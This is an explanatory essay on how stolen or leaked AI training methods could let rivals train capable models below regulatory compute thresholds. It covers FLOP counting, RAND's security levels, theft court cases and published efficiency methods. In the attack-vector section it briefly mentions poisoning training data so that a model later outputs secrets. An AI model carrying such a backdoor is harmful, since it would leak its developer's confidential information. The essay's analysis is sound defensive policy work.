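# How stolen AI training methods could let rivals train frontier models below compute thresholds

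## What training-compute thresholds are for and how a better recipe weakens them

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law or an international agreement places duties on whoever trains an AI model. Developers can usually train a model below the threshold without telling anyone, but above it they may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or, under some proposed treaties, abandon the training run. Thresholds are based on computation because, over the past decade, the most capable models have mostly been the ones that took the most computation to train.

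That regularity depends on developers using roughly the same methods. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, and leading companies keep many of those methods secret. A rival who stole them could train a strong model in a smaller run than regulators or intelligence analysts would expect, perhaps one small enough that the rules wouldn't apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips, calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to that approach. Theft is a special case of that threat because it lowers the requirement for one party, suddenly and out of public view.

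### Counting the computation

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. During training, the model processes data and a program gradually adjusts the parameters. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is a total, not a rate per second. An Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 10,000 years, or 100,000 chips a little over five weeks. Real runs take longer because chips training language models typically reach only 20 to 60 per cent of their peak speed.

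For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Software splits the training text into word fragments called tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains where the factor of six in the rule comes from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The program then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. The rule works well. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a detailed calculation.

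The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts this formula for some large language models. It also accepts a hardware estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Either way, the Commission allows an error of 30 per cent.

Neither calculation measures how good the training methods were. Two developers who train models of the same size on the same number of tokens will get the same figure, even if one model is much better. The Commission's guidelines also let developers leave out compute that helped only through lessons people learned from it, such as compute used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. A developer that invented a method and one that stole it would therefore report the same compute for the same run.

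### Why regulators use it

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for thresholds. Their argument begins with scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it. These correlations are loose, so Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and to base decisions about safety measures mostly on tests of the models themselves.

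Developers can estimate a large run's compute in advance because they settle the architecture and the amount of data before it begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to the main run, which they estimate happens between a few days and two weeks before training starts. Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without learning anything about the model's design. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

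Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to cheat because, *for a given architecture and training algorithm*, a developer cannot cut compute without also getting a weaker model. They treat better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion, and they expect the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually, which would give regulators time to revise the threshold. But a theft changes the thief's algorithms overnight, and the regulator has no published result showing that the threshold is out of date.

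Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, had gone further in 2024 and called fixed thresholds shortsighted, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Erben and colleagues, again including Heim, concede part of this. They write that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, and that if efficiency outpaced the growth of training runs, regulators would have to lower their thresholds, which would then cover many older models. They would rather stop tracking a fixed level of capability and set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day. That is sensible for a regulator who wants to watch the frontier, but less useful to one who fears a particular dangerous ability, since the compute needed to reach that ability falls every year regardless of where the frontier is.

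### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes what is at risk of theft. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them more efficient or more capable, and sorts them by the stage at which a developer applies them.

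Training insights apply before and during the main training run. They include new architectures, such as the transformer, which today's language models are built on, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), and findings about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Post-training insights improve a model after that run, usually at low cost. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Inference insights make the finished model run faster or use less memory, or get better answers from it, for example by prompting it to reason step by step.

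Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count methods for handling data as insights, but not model weights (the finished parameters) or raw datasets. For example, a procedure for deciding which web pages to keep would count, but a copy of a large part of the web would not. They also exclude general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. The insights that remain range from a few sentences of conversation to tens of thousands of lines of code.

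These kinds of insight matter for a threshold in different ways. A better optimiser directly reduces the FLOP needed to train a given model. A better post-training method adds a lot of capability for little compute, so a developer can start from a smaller base model. An inference method changes what the model can do or what it costs to run, but not the training total. A full training recipe, the set of choices that turns compute and data into a model, combines many insights of the first two kinds.

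### Measuring what a better method saves

The standard measure of improvement in training methods is the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the factor f by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If the old method needs compute C, the new one needs C/f.

Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train with the old method. By the rule of thumb, that could be a trillion active parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens. A new method with an efficiency gain of 4 would reach the same performance with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train half as many parameters on half as many tokens.

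*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to use published results to estimate how much training compute an improvement is worth. The procedure compares a smaller model that has the improvement with a larger model that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the smaller model performs better and the larger one took five times as much compute to train, the improvement is worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute on that test. The procedure also works for methods that developers apply after training, so very different kinds of insight can be measured on the same scale.

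A gain of 4 is meaningful only for a stated amount of compute and a stated baseline. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because some improvements are worth more in large runs than in small ones. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design widened as compute grew. A factor measured in small trials may therefore be too high or too low for a frontier run. The baseline matters because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, progress can look exponential against one reference method and non-existent against another. For a theft, the right baseline is whatever the rival already knew. Ten years of AI progress may be worth an enormous factor, but the rival already knows most of it from journals and gains nothing by stealing that part.

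Let C be the compute the rival would have needed with its own methods, and T the threshold. The stolen methods bring the run below the threshold if their gain, the factor by which they cut the compute needed, is larger than C/T. If C is 10^26 and T is 5 × 10^25, any gain above 2 is enough. If T is 10^25, the EU AI Act's threshold, a gain of 4 leaves the run well over it, and the rival would need a gain of more than 10.

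A stolen recipe makes the thief as efficient as the victim, but no more so. If the victim needs 10^26 FLOP for its newest model, so does the thief, and a threshold that covers one run covers the other. The thief saves compute when it aims at a fixed target, such as the level of last year's best models, because the stolen methods can reach that level with less compute than the victim used last year. Theft is therefore most damaging to thresholds based on estimates of how much compute a dangerous model needs using publicly known methods.

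### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Most public discussion of AI theft has been about weights. A thief who copies a leading model's weights can immediately run and adapt the model without doing any research. Training-compute thresholds barely apply in this case, because the large training run has already taken place on the victim's machines. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips.

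Stolen methods give a thief what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply a better architecture or a better way of selecting data to successive generations of models and adapt it to its own equipment. Their example is a rival who learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it in public. That rival would have had no new model to use, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterward. The advantage is of little use to someone who lacks the chips, data or engineers for a training run, though such a thief might sell the methods to a party that has them.

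Someone who steals training methods still has to carry out a training run, which others could detect, while someone who steals a model's weights may not need one. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, and a stolen model good enough to do AI research could help its new owner find new methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this last possibility the most alarming in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024). He also argued that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would help China little without the recipe.

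### The argument step by step

The claim that theft could undercut compute thresholds needs all of the following to be true:

1. Methods that a leading developer has not published reach a rival.
2. The methods save a substantial amount of training compute, compared with what the rival could already do.
3. The rival has the chips, data and skilled people to make the methods work.
4. The resulting run falls below a threshold that it would otherwise have crossed.
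5. No regulator, inspector or intelligence service notices the run in some other way.

Evidence for one step is little evidence for the next, and conditions that make one step easier can make another harder. A large state programme is well placed to apply what it steals, but foreign governments watch its data centres. A small group would be harder to detect and would benefit most from the compute saving, but it is the least likely to have the engineers to apply the methods. Staying below a legal threshold is also different from avoiding detection. A reporting law applies only to developers within its jurisdiction, and a rival prepared to steal might not have reported its training run anyway. For that rival, the size of the run matters because it affects the chance of detection. The legal threshold matters more for a company that acquires a competitor's methods, perhaps through a new employee,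 and otherwise obeys the rules.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories guarded their secrets very poorly, and estimated that stealing those secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He was writing about the race between the United States and China, and his estimate was a forecast extrapolated from the past trend in efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat leakage in far more detail and agree that stolen insights could make up for a shortage of hardware, but they deliberately do not quantify what any particular theft would be worth.

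In his paper, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of compute and gathers all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Better algorithms would weaken such an agreement in two ways. First, developers could train dangerous models within the permitted compute, so governments would have to lower the limit. Later, developers could train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Because he is concerned with progress across the whole field, the agreement he describes would also restrict research into more capable AI. That restriction can slow the discovery of new methods, but it would do nothing about methods that a rival had copied before the agreement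 took effect.

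## How training methods leave a laboratory

The security specialists RAND consulted think a determined attacker could steal a company's training methods, and they worry more about people than about computers. Prosecutors, companies and a witness before Congress have described several losses since 2022 at AI companies and their suppliers, but nobody has publicly shown that any of these losses helped a rival train a model.

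### Why methods are hard to contain

One person can memorise a small insight, while a large engineering system takes effort to copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so defenders can't assume that the most valuable insights are also the largest. The transformer's central idea is so compact that, according to participants in their study, it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a secret about training often amounts to a few sentences, perhaps only one, which an intruder could find in internal documents or chat messages.

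A training method is also more likely to leak when more people need to know it. A small team can keep some secrets to itself, but a company gains nothing from a better method until the engineers who run the training adopt it, and each of them could then leak it.

The same insight also tends to exist in several forms at once, such as code, internal documents and the memories of the people who wrote the training recipe, and each form needs its own protection. Weights are simpler to guard because a company can keep them on its servers and off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

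Outsiders can work out some insights without stealing them. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors can see that the approach works and try to reproduce it. But a small change to the training procedure may leave no visible sign in the finished model, in which case a rival can get it only by discovering it independently or learning it from someone inside the company.

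How much a rival gains from a stolen method depends on how widely it applies and how long the advantage lasts. A method that works across many kinds of models and chips helps a rival more than one tied to the victim's equipment. The advantage ends when a better technique replaces the method or other researchers discover it, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say can take anywhere from weeks to years. A theft therefore weakens a compute threshold only for as long as the rival would otherwise have lacked the method.

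*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) compares how much data a thief would have to move to steal a model's weights and to steal training methods. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario about a race between American and Chinese AI companies. Dean assumed that stealing a leading model's weights would require moving about 2 terabytes in a month, while stealing recent methods would require moving about 1 kilobyte, which is fewer than 200 words. On those figures, the weights are about two billion times as large, although Dean puts the ratio at around a million.

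The kilobyte figure comes from Dean, who defines a successful theft as obtaining a tenth of the 10 most useful kilobytes of information from the past month. Nobody has measured how much that would help a rival. But even if the estimate is far off, a company can slow the theft of weights by limiting how much data leaves its data centres, while the same limit does nothing about an employee who can recite a paragraph from memory.

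### The routes that worry experts most

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which of five classes of attacker could carry out each kind of attack and how well various defences would work. The researchers converted these yes-or-no judgements into scores from 1 to 5 and looked for gaps between what attackers could do and what the defences could prevent. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

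The resulting catalogue contains 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at an insight, in nine categories. These range from software attacks and stolen passwords to physical entry, compromised suppliers and human intelligence, which means spying by getting information from people. Thirty-eight of the vectors come from an earlier RAND study of how to protect weights. The researchers added six for insights. Five of those involve watching, listening to or talking with people, including after they have left the company, and the sixth involves tampering with training data so that a model later outputs secrets.

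The classes of attacker range from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state's top-priority operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The experts thought several routes were open even to the amateur, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceiving staff and contacting former employees. These routes require little technical skill because they mainly exploit the defender's mistakes.

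Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. They were particularly concerned about employees who unintentionally reveal information in casual conversation or at conferences, where technical controls can't help much.

These are opinions about what attackers could do, and the study doesn't count how often they have done it. The panel also leaned heavily towards security, with only one participant who had expertise in AI research and three in human intelligence gathering. It was therefore better placed to judge how information escapes than which information a rival would need.

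Dean's forecast puts the number of people with access to a substantial share of a leading American company's newest secrets at about 2,000 in 2026. Dean assumes that 1 per cent of them, or 20 people, are passing information to China, as spies or under coercion. This estimate starts from the approximate share of spies among the 1,000 most important workers on the Manhattan Project, so it depends on a single comparison with a wartime weapons programme.

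Much of the know-how that leaves a laboratory may leave without any spying. Toner told senators that researchers frequently carry secrets in their heads when they change employers, sometimes moving to a different country. Whether such a transfer breaks the law depends on what the researcher discloses and to whom. A lawful transfer weakens a compute threshold as much as a theft does, provided the new employer didn't already know the method.

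### What the documented cases establish

The most detailed court record concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Over the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and began to found another himself. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

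A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's reasoning that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to make money from that government, and did not indicate that he meant to give it secrets.

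On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. Such secrets help a company build a computing cluster and keep its chips in use. They might let a rival finish training sooner or with fewer chips, but they would not reduce its training compute. The Justice Department's account of the trial does not mention any model trained with the material. It describes plans and pitches to investors. According to Courthouse News, Ding argued that he had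 never been able to disclose the secrets.

An intrusion at OpenAI in 2023 came closer to training methods. Toner testified that an attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and extracted proprietary information about how it develops its technology. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, but the testimony cites a July 2024 New York Times article for this incident. It doesn't identify the attacker, the methods involved or any later use of them. The incident therefore shows that an outsider could reach this kind of information, but not how valuable the information was.

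In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, xAI alleged that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take with him to OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI the following month. It argued that OpenAI was interested in how xAI had developed Grok and in its advanced training techniques (Konduparty, 2026). If xAI's claims were true, this would be the kind of leak that could lower a competitor's compute needs.

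xAI could not make the case against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in June 2026 and barred xAI from bringing the same claim again. As Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never had xAI's secrets. The dismissal turned on OpenAI's conduct, so it did not settle whether Li had taken anything.

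Lin also treated questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring, and employers could hardly recruit without asking them. A company might therefore learn something useful from a competitor's former staff, or even from people it interviews and never hires, without the competitor being able to prove any wrongdoing.

The most recent of these losses came in April 2026, about two weeks before Toner's testimony, when hackers breached Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI developers. They took four terabytes of data, much of which Toner thought could probably help train advanced models. Raw datasets fall outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, but a rival might also learn from data prepared for a particular developer what that developer is trying to teach its models. In describing the breach, Toner did not mention any model trained on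 the stolen data.

### Losses that nobody notices

Ding left a trail of uploads, attackers broke into computer systems at OpenAI and Mercor, and Li, by xAI's account, confessed. Someone who remembers a method and explains it to a new employer leaves much less evidence. The known cases therefore probably over-represent copied files and break-ins, and they are a poor guide to how often people pass on methods by word of mouth.

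Even the copying of files can take a long time to detect. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected Ding's copying, but he had started the uploads in May 2022 and could still download the material 19 months later. Attackers who exploit an unknown software flaw may stay hidden for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study that found an average of 6.9 years between an attacker's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure by somebody else.

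Victims can't easily recognise a theft from the thief's products either, because a stolen method may leave no mark on the finished model for them to compare. If a rival releases a surprisingly good model after a modest training run, it may have stolen a method, hired someone who knew it or invented one of its own. It may also have used distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner warns that Chinese AI researchers are innovative and that policy attributing their progress to theft alone would be mistaken.

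With so little evidence either way, people rely on assumptions. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China had fully penetrated the American laboratories and was downloading their research and code every night. He gave no evidence for this in the quoted passage. A laboratory would still struggle to prove him wrong, because finding no thefts could also mean that the spies had avoided detection.

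A company that discovers a theft may have little reason to announce it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on protecting AI systems from theft, Miles Brundage points out that a company may suffer no financial or reputational harm from a hack the public never hears about, even if the hack harms its users and national security.

In Dean's scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American model, and the US government finds out within a month, early enough to step in and tighten security. Regulators could not count on such a warning if a training method were stolen. If they waited for evidence of a leak before lowering a compute threshold, they might wait indefinitely. They would have to allow for theft in advance, which would involve guessing what a rival already knew.

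### Compartments and the five security levels

RAND's main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, in which an AI company divides its secrets into groups and lets each employee see only what their work requires. Employees can still pass on what they know, but no single person knows very much, and fewer devices and documents contain any one secret. This could help keep a compute threshold effective. The compute saving from a full training recipe comes from many insights together, so a spy confined to one compartment might gain only a small part of it.

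Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, each designed to withstand a corresponding class of attacker. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. They describe what each level would probably require but don't tell companies which one to choose.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Burden on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
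| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Two-step login, encrypted disks, monitoring of important devices | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Low |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable limits on daily work, as in defence contracting |
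| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, encryption between compartments, shielded rooms, strict travel rules | Major changes to how researchers work, long preparation and perhaps government help |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Isolated secure buildings, security-cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe limits on staff, possibly years of construction, and probably government help |

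Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that leading developers may already have the measures in the first two levels. But the state programmes best able to use stolen training methods belong to the top two classes of attacker. A developer that stopped at level 2 would be poorly protected against them, and against its own staff, since the threat model includes insiders only from level 3. Dean was even more pessimistic in April 2025, judging it likely that a fairly amateur attempt might get important insights out of an American laboratory.

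Moving up the levels slows research. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but level 5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A company's own AI tools can also undo this separation. A coding assistant with access to a large codebase might show an employee material from a compartment they aren't allowed to access.

The 20 experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms and similar physical defences essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The experts differed on whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption, a question that RAND deliberately left to the company in its framework. Few disputed the need for strong protection or its cost.

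### Whether a recipe is worth guarding

Aschenbrenner was alarmed by the laboratories' security but thought that they could defend their methods. He estimated that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the important implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea, and that the company could vet and monitor those few. He compared laboratories to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people in that business told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. The comparison is more reassuring about leaks to commercial competitors than about theft by a state that makes AI a priority for its intelligence services. Aschenbrenner himself thought companies would need government help against such a state.

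He also responded to the complaint that security lowers productivity. A laboratory that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for security may fall behind its domestic rivals, so none wants to go first. He argued that if all of them accepted it, the United States would keep most of its pace and stop giving its results away.

Dean forecast that, as AI systems took over more of the research in 2027, a leading American company could cut the number of people with privileged access to about 200 and then to about 100. Dean still thought it likely that a state making a top-priority effort would have at least one spy or coerced employee among the 200.

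Brundage disagrees with "security doomers", who believe that companies can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of their case, including that attackers need to succeed only once and that some traditional precautions don't suit AI companies. For example, these companies couldn't require security clearances for everyone, because so many of their important staff are not American citizens. But he thinks defenders can achieve the narrower goal of protecting model weights.

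Brundage argues that a leading model's weights can be protected because they fill several terabytes and almost nobody, including the company's own researchers, needs direct access to them. Engineers can therefore design systems that let people use a model while restricting what leaves the data centre. He cites nuclear weapons and the private keys that underpin secure communication on the internet as evidence that strong security can coexist with everyday use. Governments and companies could also share the cost of developing better tools, so that each laboratory doesn't have to solve the problem alone.

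None of this applies to training methods, as Brundage says. He suspects that protecting a large fraction of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Some are probably worth guarding for a time. He is reassured that methods are useful only to someone with computing hardware, which he considers relatively governable. This is less reassuring for a compute threshold, because a better training method reduces the hardware a rival needs.

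## How better algorithms reduce the compute of a training run

Most individual improvements that researchers have measured cut training compute by less than half. A few have saved far more, mainly in large runs, and these account for most of the progress of the past decade. This section uses public methods to show how much compute a method can save and how the saving changes with the size of the run, because outsiders cannot directly measure a laboratory's unpublished methods.

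### Saving operations and saving time

Under the rule of thumb for training compute, a method lowers the FLOP count if it lets the model reach the same performance with fewer active parameters or fewer training tokens. A method that does neither doesn't change the count, even if it saves a lot of time or money.

FlashAttention, a well-known example, reorganises one of the transformer's main calculations so that chips spend less time moving data in and out of memory. Gundlach and colleagues class it among the advances that save time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. If 10,000 A100 chips carried out a run of 10^25 FLOP at a quarter of their peak speed, it would take 148 days. Software that doubled their speed would let them finish in 74 days, or let 5,000 chips finish in 148. The developer would still report 10^25 FLOP, because the higher share of peak speed offsets the shorter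 running time or the smaller number of chips. Such savings, like those in the Google files that Linwei Ding copied, don't help anyone stay under a legal threshold, although a run that needs fewer chips may be harder to notice.

Other methods make large runs possible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public recipes from 2019 to 2025 and found that the newest recipe needed only 3.7 times less compute than the oldest at 10^19 FLOP. Better data saved considerably more. As models and clusters grow, however, training tends to become unstable or run out of memory. Much of the research on recipes went into preventing that, and Patel and Han don't conclude that it was unimportant. A rival without those methods might be unable to complete a frontier run, and a compute-equivalent gain measured on small models doesn't capture that handicap.

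### Using less of the model for each token

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a dense model's largest components with many smaller ones, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. The model can store a lot of information across all its parameters, but its training compute depends only on the ones used for each token.

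Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to compare how much compute dense and mixture-of-experts models needed to reach the same loss. The mixture-of-experts models saved more compute as each token used a smaller share of the experts, down to 0.8 per cent, the lowest share tested. The saving also grew with the size of the run. From experiments of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the researchers predicted that a model using about 3 per cent of its experts per token would need less than a seventh of a dense model's compute at 10^22 FLOP.

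They then tested the prediction on a larger pair of models: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model did slightly better. By the rule of thumb, its training took 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense model. This is only one pair of models, but the prediction held for a run about 17 times larger than any it was based on.

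Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with a gain of at most 2, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, argues this is too low. It cites the Ant Group result and another study that estimated a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The second estimate is much larger even though it is for a much smaller run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In both studies, however, the gain rises with compute.

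Any serious rival already knows about mixture-of-experts models, so it could gain only from a better version. Better versions are possible because performance depends on the details of the design. Tian and colleagues found that experts can be too small as well as too large, and that a model performs worse when its router overuses some experts. But the gain from a better version is much smaller than the gain from adopting the design. According to their fitted formula, a developer that cuts the share of experts it uses per token from 7.8 to 3.1 per cent would reduce its training compute by a further factor of about 1.5 at 10^22 FLOP.

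Developers also have reasons not to choose the design with the lowest FLOP count. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise found that models using a smaller share of their experts reached lower loss at every compute budget. The best of these designs had fewer active parameters but more in total, and the chips must hold all of them in memory. As the title suggests, the best design per FLOP may therefore not be the best for a real cluster. A company that pays for chips by the hour might accept a higher FLOP count to keep them busy, whereas a rival trying to stay below a threshold might use its chips less fully to lower the FLOP count.

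### Dividing compute between model and data

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

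Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla rule is correct and calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule would waste. Under Kaplan's rule, a run of 10^23 FLOP would train a model with about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule would make the model a fifteenth of that size and train it on fifteen times as much text. By their formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule improves compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. The calculation assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developer used.

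The Chinchilla rule can be stated in one sentence and applied without special engineering. If DeepMind had kept it secret, it would have been easy to leak, and it would have been valuable in large training runs to a rival with enough text.

Developers don't always try to minimise training compute. Patel and Han write that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A rival more worried about a threshold than about running costs could, without stealing anything, reach the same performance with fewer FLOP by training a larger model on less text.

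### Better optimisers

AdamW, for years the standard optimiser, adjusts each parameter separately after each batch of training text, based on that parameter's recent history. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. A better optimiser saves compute because the model learns more from each token and so needs fewer tokens.

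Researchers disagree about how much compute better optimisers save. Several papers had claimed that new optimisers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately. It found that many of the claimed gains came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Extending the trend, the paper predicted that Muon, one of the alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

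Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, also suspected that badly chosen settings explained the shrinking gains. The best learning rate changes as a model grows, and searching for it again at every size would take too much compute. Muon and two related optimisers kept a gain of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers used careful rules to adjust the settings, but the gain quickly disappeared under the wrong rules.

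Later tests also suggest that the gain survives in larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) modified Muon to keep the overall size of each weight matrix constant. This raised its gain at 1.2 billion parameters from about 1.1 to between 1.2 and 1.3, and the modified version also beat AdamW in a single comparison at 8 billion. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) measured a gain of 1.55 for ordinary Muon on mixture-of-experts models, which barely changed as compute increased. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained models with up to 72 billion total parameters on as many as 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP, another newer optimiser, consistently beat AdamW, so the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters looks doubtful.

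Part of the advantage of Muon and SOAP at Nvidia was that training finished sooner. AdamW performed worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP worked with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Larger batches let more chips work on the same run at once, which shortens the run but doesn't in itself reduce the FLOP count.

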